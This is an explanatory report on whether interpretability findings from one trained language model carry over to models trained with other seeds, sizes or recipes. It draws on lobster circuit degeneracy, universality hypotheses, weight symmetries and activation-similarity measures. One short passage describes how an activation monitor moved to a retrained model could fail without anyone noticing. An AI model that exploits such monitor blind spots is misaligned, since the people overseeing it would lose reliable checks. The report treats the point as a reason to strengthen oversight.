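# Whether interpretations of one trained model transfer to other models with the same behavior

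## Trained models, random seeds and the question of transfer

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by tracing the computation through the network's parts. They usually study one trained network, but often write as though their findings applied to others. Researchers don't yet know whether an explanation of one trained model holds for other models with the same behavior, and much of what they hope to achieve depends on the answer.

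A well-known study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), examined how GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The study traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads (components explained below). Together, these heads find the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

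Models trained from different random starting points can complete the same sentences about equally well. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use five models that have GPT-2 small's architecture, share one training recipe and differ from one another only in their random seed. These five and GPT-2 small itself, which OpenAI trained separately, all score between 98.9% and 99.8% on the Mary-and-John task. The account of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small may be true of the other five models as well, true of them only in outline, or not true of them at all.

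There are reasonable grounds both to doubt and to expect that interpretations transfer between models with the same behavior. Neuroscientists have found that neural circuits with very different parameters can produce nearly the same output. However, many interpretability researchers have worked on the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at the same internal mechanisms.

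### How a model comes to be

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-2 small has about 124 million of them. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are noise. At each training step, the network receives a batch of text, a program measures how badly it predicted each next token (a word or piece of a word), and an optimizer shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A training run is the full series of these steps, from random weights to finished model. In the Pythia suite, a family of language models released openly for research, a run takes 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of text in each.

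A random seed is the starting number for the formula a computer uses to generate "random" numbers. In training, the seed fixes the starting weights and, usually, the order of the training data. Training with the same recipe but a different seed produces a different model.

How much the seed controls varies from study to study. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new training runs to each of five Pythia model sizes. The training software shuffles the documents before cutting them into training sequences, so different seeds change the sequences themselves as well as their order. The seed controls less in fine-tuning, the short extra training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes 200 fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa-base, an English language model. The seed set the order of the fine-tuning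 data, the neurons that were switched off at random during training, and the starting weights of the final classification layer. All other weights started from the same pretrained values. Two models described as "differing only in the seed" may therefore share most of their training or only the procedure used to train them.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network at one point in its training. Each Pythia run has 154: the untrained network, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step to the end.

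### The parts that explanations refer to

GPT-2 small and the Pythia models are transformers, the dominant architecture for language models. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for every token of the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

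An attention head moves information between positions in the text by reading the residual stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. It computes where to read separately from what to copy. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. If x is the stream arriving at an attention layer and h₁ to h₁₂ are that layer's heads, then the stream leaving it is x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x). In the Mary-and-John circuit, the heads that Wang and colleagues named "name movers" copy the name from the position of "Mary" to the last position of the sentence, where the model produces its output.

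A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the values that flow through it, change with every input. Researchers look for features in these activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) also require that a feature cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Single neurons are often a poor guide to features, since one neuron may respond to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars.

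To get around this, researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) call a valuable tool. An SAE is a second network, trained to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Because each SAE has its own weights and seed, comparing SAE features between two language models, with one SAE for each, means comparing the products of four training runs.

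A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out a given behavior. The usual evidence for a circuit comes from ablation, which means removing or neutralizing a component to see how the output changes. The crude method is to set the component's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average value they normally receive. They instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name an attention head was passing along but preserves the fact that it was passing a name.

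To test the whole circuit, the researchers ablated everything outside it and checked that it does the task as well as the full model, contains all the components the model uses for the task, and contains no unnecessary ones. All three checks concern GPT-2 small's own weights, so a circuit could pass them and still describe only that network.

### Three kinds of other model

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit analysis covers a single model, and often a single checkpoint. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically do not know whether it also exists in the larger GPT-2 medium, in a model trained from a different seed, or at an earlier step of training. An explanation might hold in one of these cases and fail in another.

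A model trained from another seed is the most similar, since it has the same architecture, data and training settings and differs only by chance. A model of another size has more or fewer layers, heads and dimensions, so researchers must restate a claim such as "these 26 heads do it" before testing it there. The third kind is a model from another training stage or recipe: an earlier checkpoint of the same run, a fine-tuned descendant, or a network trained on different data.

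Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a "model instance" by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Changing the size alters the architecture, changing the seed alters the initial parameters and usually the order of the data, and changing the recipe may alter any of the three. Two checkpoints from the same run share all three but are still different networks, so for this report the definition also needs to include the training step.

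Trott's own study compares models trained from different random seeds within each of several model sizes. Trott reasons that a general science of these mechanisms should at least work when models differ as little as possible. That seems right, and a failure to transfer between seeds would be evidence against any broader claim. Success would still leave transfer across model sizes and training recipes untested.

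In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish conclusions about an artifact, meaning one particular set of trained weights, from conclusions about the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the data, the way of choosing starting weights and the training objective. "GPT-2 small does this with 26 heads" is a claim about an artifact, while "Transformers trained on web text learn to do this" is a claim about a procedure, for which a single artifact is a sample of one. They trained 25 copies of BERT, a widely used language model, with different starting weights and data orders so that others could check a finding on more than one copy.

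Few such collections exist, mainly because training them takes so much computing. One MultiBERTs run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialized chips. PolyPythias covers ten seeds at each of its five sizes but stops at 410 million parameters, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to limited computing power. They also mention a set of ten models with 7 billion parameters each, whose intermediate checkpoints were not public when they wrote. Evidence about seeds therefore comes largely from models that are small by current standards.

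### Three senses of same behavior

"The same behavior" is just as loose a phrase. The weakest sense is equal accuracy, meaning that two models get about the same share of answers right. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) notes that comparing accuracy is popular and easy, but that a single score per model leaves out a lot. Two models that are each 90% accurate may make exactly the same mistakes, or they may err on entirely different inputs and so disagree on 20% of all inputs.

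A stricter sense of "same behavior" is that the models give the same outputs on the tested inputs. The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the fraction of inputs on which two models' answers differ. Because models can agree by chance, researchers often use Cohen's kappa instead, defined as κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two models agree on 70% of test questions and chance alone would give 25%, κ is 0.6. Van der Wal and colleagues report accuracy and kappa separately for this reason. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* first keeps only models whose accuracy does not differ significantly, then keeps only texts to which all of those models assign the same label.

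High accuracy narrows the gap between these two senses. He and colleagues compare six models on the Mary-and-John task, and the least and most accurate have error rates of 1.1% and 0.2%, so on the same prompts these two can pick different names at most 1.3% of the time. But models that pick the same name can still give it different probabilities. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, with the rest spread over other continuations. Another copy could choose the correct name just as reliably while giving it an average probability of 80%. Whether the two copies count as giving the same output depends on whether we compare their choices or their probabilities.

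In the strictest sense, two networks have the same behavior if they compute the same function, giving the same output on every possible input. Mathematicians can prove this for small networks built for the purpose. No test can establish it for a language model, because there are too many possible prompts to try. Klabunde and colleagues warn that agreement on a test set may only reflect easy inputs, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences.

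What a difference in mechanism means depends on which sense of "same behavior" is in use. If two models have equal accuracy but often give different answers, something inside them must differ, so different circuits are unsurprising. The harder case, which opens the paper by He and colleagues, is two networks that compute exactly the same function in different ways. Comparisons between separately trained models use a looser standard, matching the models on accuracy or on answers to a particular set of prompts. A claim that the "same behavior" came from different circuits is only as strong as that match.

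### Why transfer matters in practice

Developers often retrain and replace their models, so an explanation that took months may describe a model that is no longer in use by the time anyone wants to rely on it. Trott quotes an early statement of the stakes from a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and consult it for each new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

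This concern is more serious when safety depends on the explanation. Bereska and Gavves present mechanistic interpretability as a way to check that AI systems are aligned with human values. Such an audit checks whether something harmful lies behind a model's acceptable outputs. Good behavior was not enough to rule this out for the first model, so it is not enough for the next model either.

Another example is a monitor that reads one direction in a model's residual stream and raises an alarm when the value is high. If the developer moves the monitor to a retrained model in which that direction means something else, the monitor may fail without anyone noticing. The new model scores as well as the old one and the monitor still produces numbers, so the developer may take the lack of alarms as a sign that nothing is wrong.

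One reply is that transfer will matter less as the tools improve, because software that can quickly and easily find the circuits in each new model would remove the need to guess from the old one. Trott accepts that this would reduce the need to extrapolate but thinks a theory of what carries over would still be worth having, partly because someone would have to make sense of all the separate findings. Even with automated tools, developers have to decide which checks to repeat after every retraining and which to carry forward, and they can't decide this without assuming something about transfer.

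## Degeneracy: different neural circuits with the same output

Neuroscientists faced the question of transfer before interpretability researchers did. Like interpretability researchers, they tend to study a few individuals and draw conclusions about the whole species. Many of them assumed that a neural circuit works only if the parameters of its neurons and synapses have particular values. If so, two animals with the same behavior should have nearly the same circuit, and averaging measurements from many animals should give approximately the true values. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tested this assumption by simulating many versions of a small circuit from the lobster's stomach. Hundreds of thousands of these versions produced a normal rhythm, even though their parameters were very different.

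Biologists call a system degenerate when structurally different elements perform the same function or yield the same output, and redundant when identical elements do so. Gerald Edelman, who had studied degeneracy in the immune system, and Joseph Gally set out the general idea in a 2001 paper, *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, contrasts a boat with two identical engines, which has redundancy, with a boat that has sails and oars, which has degeneracy. According to *Brain’s Best Kept Secret*, the classic biological case is the genetic code, in which several different codons (three-letter sequences) specify the same amino acid.

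In Edelman and Gally's account, degenerate elements can produce the same output in one context and different outputs in another. For example, sails and oars can both move a ship, but sails fail when the wind drops and oars fail when the crew tires. Identical spare parts, by contrast, respond alike to any change in conditions.

Degeneracy can occur within one system, such as a boat with both sails and oars, or between systems, such as a sailing boat and a rowing boat that cross a lake in the same time. Someone who had studied only the sailing boat would be wrong to assume that the rowing boat moves the same way. The lobster research concerns degeneracy between systems, as does the question of whether an explanation of one trained model holds for another.

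### Simulating the pyloric rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives muscles in the rear part of a crustacean's stomach. It is well suited to studying degeneracy because experimenters can find the same neurons in every animal, know how those neurons connect, and can easily measure the output.

The neurons fire in bursts, in a fixed order that repeats about every 1.5 seconds in lobsters. A pacemaker group of one anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons bursts on its own. Each burst inhibits and silences the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and the five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons. When the burst ends, these neurons rebound and fire bursts of their own, LP first and PY soon after. Every chemical synapse in the circuit is inhibitory, so the order depends largely on how fast each neuron recovers.

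Prinz and colleagues reduced the circuit to three model cells, one for the whole pacemaker group, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. Seven synapses connect them. The pacemaker inhibits LP and PY, each through one fast and one slow synapse. LP inhibits the pacemaker, and LP and PY inhibit each other. The main parameter is conductance, or how readily a synapse or membrane channel passes current. Synaptic conductance is given in nanosiemens (nS).

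Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nS, and the three synapses onto PY could also have 1 nS. A synapse at 0 nS is absent, and one at 100 nS is strong enough to hold the receiving neuron near a fixed voltage for as long as the input lasts. The researchers also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. These versions differ in eight membrane conductances, which determine how a neuron fires on its own. One pacemaker version has four times the sodium conductance of another. The researchers chose all 16 versions from an earlier database of almost 1.7 million model neurons because they behave as real neurons of each type do in isolation.

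There are 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 ways to set the synapses and 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 ways to choose the cells, which makes 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating all of them took the researchers several months on a computer cluster. They then applied stricter and stricter tests to the output.

| Test | Circuits that pass | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| None (all simulated circuits) | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts come in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
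| All 15 measures also fall within the range of 99 lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All 15 measures also lie within 10% of a chosen fast circuit | 534 | 0.003% |
| The same, for a chosen medium-speed circuit | 633 | 0.003% |
| The same, for a chosen slow circuit | 207 | 0.001% |

Most circuits failed the test of burst order. In some, a cell stayed silent or fired without pause, and in others PY burst before LP. The next test used 15 measures, including the length of the cycle, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. The researchers recorded these measures in 99 lobsters and accepted any value within two standard deviations of the mean. Each of the 150 combinations of cells could still produce a rhythm that passed.

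Two standard deviations is a loose standard, since it allows a cycle of 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. The 10% groups meet a stricter one. To form them, the researchers picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit from those that had passed, and for each collected every passing circuit that differed from it by less than 10% on all 15 measures. Even within these groups, most synapses varied over the full range from 0 to 100 nS, so perfect measurements of one circuit would not reliably predict the strength of most synapses in another circuit from the same group.

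### What the working circuits had in common

The synapse from LP to PY, for example, hardly varied in strength. It exceeded 3 nS in only 0.1% of the 452,516 circuits that matched the lobsters, and it never exceeded 30 nS. This is probably because PY normally starts to fire slightly before LP has finished, and strong inhibition from LP would prevent that. Earlier experiments had found that this synapse is weak in real animals too.

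The fast, medium and slow groups each contained every version of LP and of PY, but the pacemaker versions differed between groups. The pacemaker's own speed therefore largely set the speed of the whole circuit, whichever versions of LP and PY it contained.

Other regularities had many exceptions. In most working circuits, LP received a strong fast synapse and a weak slow one from the pacemaker, while the slow synapse onto PY was usually strong. This arrangement lets LP recover first, which helps produce the right firing order, and it matches measurements from real ganglia. But the fast synapse onto PY was equally likely to have any of the six strengths.

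Some claims about one circuit therefore generalized. Suppose a researcher studied a single working circuit and reported that the pacemaker sets the speed, that the synapse from LP to PY is weak, and that the fast synapse from the pacemaker to PY has a strength of 30 nS. The first two claims would hold for nearly all the other circuits, and the third for about one in six. The researcher could not tell from the single circuit which claims would generalize.

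A later study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, changed the conductances in 100 pyloric models with different parameters and similar outputs. The rhythm withstood changes to synaptic conductances better than changes to the conductances of the cells' own membranes. This is another general conclusion about how the circuit responds to change, and it can hold across models that share no particular parameter value.

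All 20 million circuits, however, had the same three cell types and at most the same seven connections. The simulation could show that different connection strengths produce the rhythm, but it could not find a circuit that produces it with a quite different arrangement. Two trained networks do not share a wiring diagram like this at the level of individual components. The shares in the table also depend on which strengths the researchers chose to try, and they do not measure how often each combination occurs in living lobsters.

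### Variation measured in animals

Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006), in *Variable channel expression in identified single and electrically coupled neurons*, compared the same neurons across many crabs. They measured membrane currents and messenger RNA (mRNA), the copies of a gene from which a cell builds its channel proteins. *Modeling the Influence of Ion Channels on Neuron Dynamics in Drosophila* summarizes their work and reports that the mRNA for one potassium channel varied two- to fourfold between animals. It also cites a roughly fourfold range in the total potassium current of one identified motor neuron in fruit flies.

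Comparing the two PD neurons in each crab can show whether measurement error produced such a spread. If it did, the two neurons from one crab would differ as much as PD neurons from different crabs. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* reports that mRNA levels for the gene behind one membrane current ranged three- to fourfold across animals but matched closely in the two neurons from the same animal. Most of the spread in those levels must therefore reflect real differences between the crabs.

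*Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* (Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues, 2009) reports even wider ranges, three- to ninefold, in neurons that drive the crab's heartbeat. The mRNA levels of many pairs of channels were also correlated. The ratio between two conductances may therefore be similar across animals even when the conductances themselves vary.

Such matching does not occur everywhere. *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* (Anwar, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) reports no linear correlation between the membrane currents of the crab's LP neuron and its synaptic input. Several features of the synaptic input did vary with the length of the cycle and with the point in the cycle at which LP starts to fire.

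These studies show that parameters vary between animals with similar rhythms, but they don't show that one difference compensates for another. Grashow and colleagues tested compensation directly in *Compensation for variable intrinsic neuronal excitability by circuit-synaptic interactions* (2010) by building circuits that were part living and part simulated. They used the dynamic clamp, which *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* describes in detail. Electrodes record a neuron's voltage, a computer calculates the current that a simulated synapse or channel would pass at that voltage, and the electrodes inject that current into the cell. This lets the experimenter add a synapse of any strength to a real neuron. Grashow and colleagues found that suitable artificial conductances could compensate for differences between the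 living neurons, so that circuits containing different neurons had similar activity.

### The case for tight regulation

Some researchers who worked on the same ganglion did not accept that its parameters vary so much. Szűcs and Selverston proposed a test in *Consistent Dynamics Suggests Tight Regulation of Biophysical Parameters in a Small Network*. Suppose one lobster has a large A-current (a potassium current that delays firing), another has a small one, and each balances it with different amounts of other currents. A drug that blocks the A-current would upset the balance differently in each animal, so their rhythms should become less alike.

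In the experiment, the rhythms changed in much the same way in every animal. The drug sped up bursting by 53% on average in 12 preparations, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Drugs that blocked either of the circuit's two types of chemical synapse also had consistent effects. Szűcs and Selverston compared 11 measures of the rhythm before and after each drug and found no significant increase in variation between animals on any of them. They concluded that lobsters regulate these parameters tightly.

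That conclusion is stronger than the statistics allow. Most of the comparisons used a dozen animals or fewer, so a test could easily miss a real increase in variability. After the A-current drug, for example, the standard deviation of one measure of the timing between PD and LP bursts more than tripled, from 0.028 to 0.093, but the difference was still not statistically significant. The consistent average effects are better evidence, because they would be surprising if animals differed as freely as the simulated circuits do.

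In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of models can settle how animals build their circuits, and concluded that the matter was still open. One difficulty is that a simulated circuit passed if its rhythm looked right under one set of conditions. A real circuit must also respond reliably to the many chemicals that adjust it during an animal's life, and some of the 452,516 simulated circuits might not. Prinz and colleagues had noted in 2004 that this requirement could narrow the range of circuits.

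In *Does reliable neuromodulation require that neuronal network parameters are tightly regulated?*, Vargas and Prinz (2007) ran the missing test by simulating the A-current drug and, separately, the natural signaling chemical dopamine in all 452,516 circuits. They kept the circuits that responded as real ones do. Only a subset passed for each substance, so the critics were right that the original test was too easy. But the circuits in these subsets still differed widely in some parameters, so consistent responses to a drug do not require tightly regulated parameters. Vargas and Prinz did not report how many circuits passed, so it is unclear how much the extra test narrows the range.

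The critics' later work supported an intermediate view. Nowotny, Levi and Selverston (2008), in *Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach*, isolated the LP neurons of six lobsters. The neurons' average interval between spikes differed more than fourfold, but they responded to injected current in fairly consistent ways. The researchers then fitted a detailed model to one neuron and found that some parameters had to be set very precisely while others could take almost any value. Prinz and colleagues had found the same mixture in the synapses of their circuits.

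The objection is right that the database overstates how much real lobsters vary. The simulated synapses ranged from absent to 100 nS, while the measured differences between animals are mostly two- to sixfold. Szűcs and Selverston noted that many direct measurements of currents show even less variation, and that an animal's recent activity and the limits of recording methods may explain some of what remains. But even a threefold difference between animals with the same rhythm makes a parameter value from one animal a poor guide to its value in another.

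Szűcs and Selverston also limited their claim to very small circuits, where nearly every neuron is needed. They expected more variation in networks of hundreds or thousands of neurons, and cited a snail circuit in which the synapse between the same two neurons is excitatory in some animals and inhibitory in others, although the behavior is consistent. A language model is much larger than any of these circuits, so even their argument gives little reason to expect models with the same behavior to have identical parameters.

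### How closely the outputs must match

The number of circuits that count as equivalent depends on how much difference in output a researcher will ignore. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence in a simulator of fruit fly walking. The simulator contains 4,604 neurons, wired according to a map of a real fly's nerve cord. An earlier study reduced it to 148 neurons that still produce a walking rhythm: the one that experimenters stimulate, 144 motor neurons, and three interneurons that link them.

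Mahdavi and colleagues scored the rhythm of the motor neurons from 0 to 1 and measured how far the score fell when they removed neurons from the full network, averaged over 32 random settings of the simulator's other parameters. The score fell by 0.017 when they kept only the 148-neuron circuit. When they also removed any one of the circuit's three interneurons, it fell by 0.912, which amounts to complete failure.

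Their searches also found other small circuits. One replaces one of the three interneurons with a different neuron and loses 0.078. Another uses a different set of four and loses 0.090. At a tolerance of 0.05, only the original circuit passes, so it looks like the unique minimal explanation of the rhythm. At 0.10, at least three circuits of 148 or 149 neurons pass. All are parts of one simulated network, so this is degeneracy within a system, but the same reasoning applies to comparisons between systems.

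More than one circuit can still meet a stricter standard. In the lobster simulations, most synapses could still vary even when all 15 measures matched to within 10%. Mahdavi and colleagues also did not prove that their circuit is unique at 0.05. Their search could remove any of 4,459 neurons, which gives about 15 billion possible sets of three, and they tried only a tiny fraction of these.

The circuit that the search finds depends on the definition of the behavior as well as the tolerance. Mahdavi and colleagues first searched for a circuit that kept the average rhythm strong, then for one that kept enough individual motor neurons oscillating. Besides the neurons that every circuit had to include, the first search kept ten and the second kept four, with only three in common. Some of this difference comes from the search itself, since three well-chosen neurons are enough for the average rhythm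 at the same tolerance.

The result also depends on averaging across settings. The 148-neuron circuit loses 0.017 on average but 0.332 in the worst of the 32 settings, so it would fail a rule that every setting must stay within 0.05. Adding one interneuron reduces the worst loss to 0.004, so the smallest circuit known to pass this stricter rule has 149 neurons.

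## Universality hypotheses and what counts as the same mechanism

Researchers who compare two trained networks don't know in advance which parts correspond, whereas the neuroscientists who compared lobster circuits could identify the same neurons in every animal. Before researchers can say whether two networks share a mechanism, they have to decide what counts as a match and work out which parts correspond.

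### From convergent learning to a periodic table

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) examined whether networks that perform equally well have learned the same features. The study compared four copies of an image classifier, trained from different starting weights, that correctly labeled between 58.65% and 58.84% of held-out images. It defined convergent learning as separate networks learning the same features, either in individual neurons or in small groups of neurons that together carry the same information.

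Many neurons in one network had a near-perfect counterpart in another, meaning a neuron whose activation rose and fell on the same images. But 17% of neurons in the first layer had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) hypothesized that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", the last of their three "speculative claims" about neural networks. They imagined a periodic table of features, which would require the strongest form of this claim to be true. They also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over and researchers must learn others afresh for each model.

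As evidence for universality, Olah and colleagues showed two kinds of neuron in four vision architectures. Curve detectors respond to curved edges at a particular angle, and high-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other. The researchers called this evidence anecdotal and said they did not know whether such simple features were typical.

They also set a higher standard of proof than correlation. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would both respond to photographs of dogs, so their activations could correlate strongly even though the features differ. To establish universality, researchers would have to work out what several features are, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that similar weights connect them in each model.

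### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, divided the universality hypothesis into two forms. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that there are underlying principles, but that each model implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Bereska and Gavves limit the strong form to "core" features and circuits in models with similar tasks, data and training techniques. In their weak form, the details can vary with the random seed, architecture and training settings.

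The strong and weak forms of universality permit different inferences. If the strong form holds, a researcher who has found the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small can infer that a model trained from another seed contains the same circuit, and only has to locate it. If only the weak form holds, the researcher can infer that the other model also finds the names and discards the repeated one, provided that this is one of the shared principles. The researcher would still have to study the second model to learn which heads do this, how many there are and what features they use. As Chughtai and colleagues put it, interpreting a single network is then "insufficient for understanding behavior across networks".

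Weak universality is hard to refute because any two networks share some principle if it is described generally enough. Both models in the example "use the context to choose a name", but so does any model that can do the task. The hypothesis is testable only if researchers state the principle precisely enough that a network could do the task and still violate it.

The meanings of these terms have also shifted. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "weak universality" for models that converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, even if the models encode them differently. They use "strong universality" for models whose internal representations converge on a common form, which is close to the Platonic representation hypothesis. A circuit that recurs in many models would therefore support strong universality as Chughtai and colleagues define it,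 but only weak universality under the newer definition. Barez and colleagues consider their weak form supported and their strong form less so, partly because recent studies found the evidence from similarity measures fragile. Chughtai and colleagues' definitions suit the question of transfer better, because an explanation of a model usually describes a circuit as well as a representation.

### Weight symmetries

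Two models can contain the same circuit even if their weights differ. Most networks have many weight symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's input-output function unchanged.

The simplest way to change a model's weights without changing its outputs is to reorder its parts. If two neurons in a layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same total. Attention heads within a layer can also be swapped, because the layer adds up their outputs. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have 12! = 479,001,600 possible orders, all of which produce the same outputs.

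Rescaling is a symmetry of networks that use the ReLU function, which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c does not change the network's output. GPT-2 small uses a smoother function, for which this is not exactly true.

Attention heads have a further symmetry. A head in GPT-2 small computes a query vector q at the current position and a key vector k at each position it could read from, and the dot products q·k determine how much it reads from each position. Applying the same rotation R to all of these vectors leaves every dot product unchanged, because (Rq)·(Rk) = q·k. The head also multiplies what it copies by a matrix V and then a matrix O, and only the product OV affects the output. A rotation between the two matrices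 cancels out, because (OR⁻¹)(RV) = OV. The individual coordinates of a head's query, key and value vectors therefore have no fixed meaning.

Rotation doesn't change the computation there because nothing nonlinear happens between the two steps. Barez and colleagues make the same point about the residual stream, where no operation singles out individual coordinates. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every component that reads from or writes to it would leave the computation the same. A layer of neurons with a function such as ReLU is different because the function acts on each neuron separately, and a rotation would mix the neurons first.

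Raw weights are a poor basis for comparing networks because different weights can compute the same function. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has two neurons and returns x for every x. It gives 3 − 0 for x = 3 and 0 − 3 for x = −3. Swapping the neurons, or rescaling one of them to get ReLU(x) − 0.1 × ReLU(−10x), changes the weights but not the output.

Suppose a researcher averages the weights of the original network and the swapped copy. The neurons' incoming weights are 1 and −1 in the original and −1 and 1 in the copy, so they average to 0, as do the outgoing weights. Both networks return x, but their average returns 0 for every input. Li and colleagues noted that averaging the weights of networks trained in parallel works poorly, and suggested matching the neurons first.

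Other differences in weights do reflect different mechanisms. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x for every input, while ReLU(x + 10) − 10 has a single neuron and returns x only when x is at least −10. At x = −12, the first returns −12 and the second returns −10. No weight symmetry connects these networks, because a symmetry leaves the output unchanged for every input. A researcher who tested only inputs between −10 and 10 would conclude that they behave identically.

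Two networks can compute the same function even when reordering and rescaling neurons cannot turn one into the other. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x + 10) − ReLU(−x − 10) − 10 both equal x for all x. Reordering and rescaling preserve the ratio of each neuron's bias to its incoming weight, which is 0 for both neurons in the first network and 10 for both in the second. The networks also respond differently to ablation. At x = −5, removing the −ReLU(−x) term changes the first network's output from −5 to 0, but removing the −ReLU(−x − 10) term has no effect on the second network, where that neuron outputs 0.

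### Comparing activations

Because of these symmetries, researchers usually compare activations instead of weights. They run the same inputs through both networks and record one layer's activations from each network in a matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. They then subtract each column's average from its entries to get the matrices X and Y. Common similarity measures vary mainly in which differences between X and Y they ignore.

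One-to-one matching pairs each neuron in X with a neuron in Y. If both layers have D neurons, xⱼ is column j of X and y₍ⱼ₎ is the column of Y paired with it, the score is

(1/D) × Σⱼ corr(xⱼ, y₍ⱼ₎),

for the pairing that makes the sum largest. The order and scale of the neurons don't affect the score, but rotations do, so the score is low if two networks spread the same information over their neurons differently. Li and colleagues gave the example of one network that uses six neurons to represent faces and another that uses five. At least one of the six will end up with an almost unrelated partner.

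They therefore also tried to predict each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of a few neurons in the other. This took an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the three higher layers, the predictions were poor even when every neuron was available, and the researchers did not fully understand why. They concluded that groups of neurons in different networks represent similar information, but that each network divides it differently among its individual neurons.

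Orthogonal Procrustes alignment rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. The distance is

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖,

where Q can be any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Reordering neurons does not affect the distance, because it is itself a combination of rotations and reflections. Stretching a single direction does. Researchers often scale both matrices to the same overall size first, so that only relative differences in scale count.

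Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, starts from pairs of inputs. For each network, it measures how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, then checks how well the two sets of similarities agree. In its linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

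which runs from 0 to 1. Rotations and changes in overall scale have no effect on it, and the two layers can have different numbers of neurons. The directions in which activations vary most dominate the score.

A similarity measure that disregards every linear change the next layer could undo, including stretches of single directions, disregards too much. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, such a measure generally gives the same score whatever the network has learned.

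Kornblith et al. (2019) tested several similarity measures on ten image classifiers with the same architecture and different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several measures based on canonical correlation, which compares the best-correlated weighted sums of neurons. This is good evidence that networks trained from different seeds organize images in similar ways at similar depths, but weaker evidence that they compute the same things, because a measure can match layers correctly by detecting only the coarse structure of each one.

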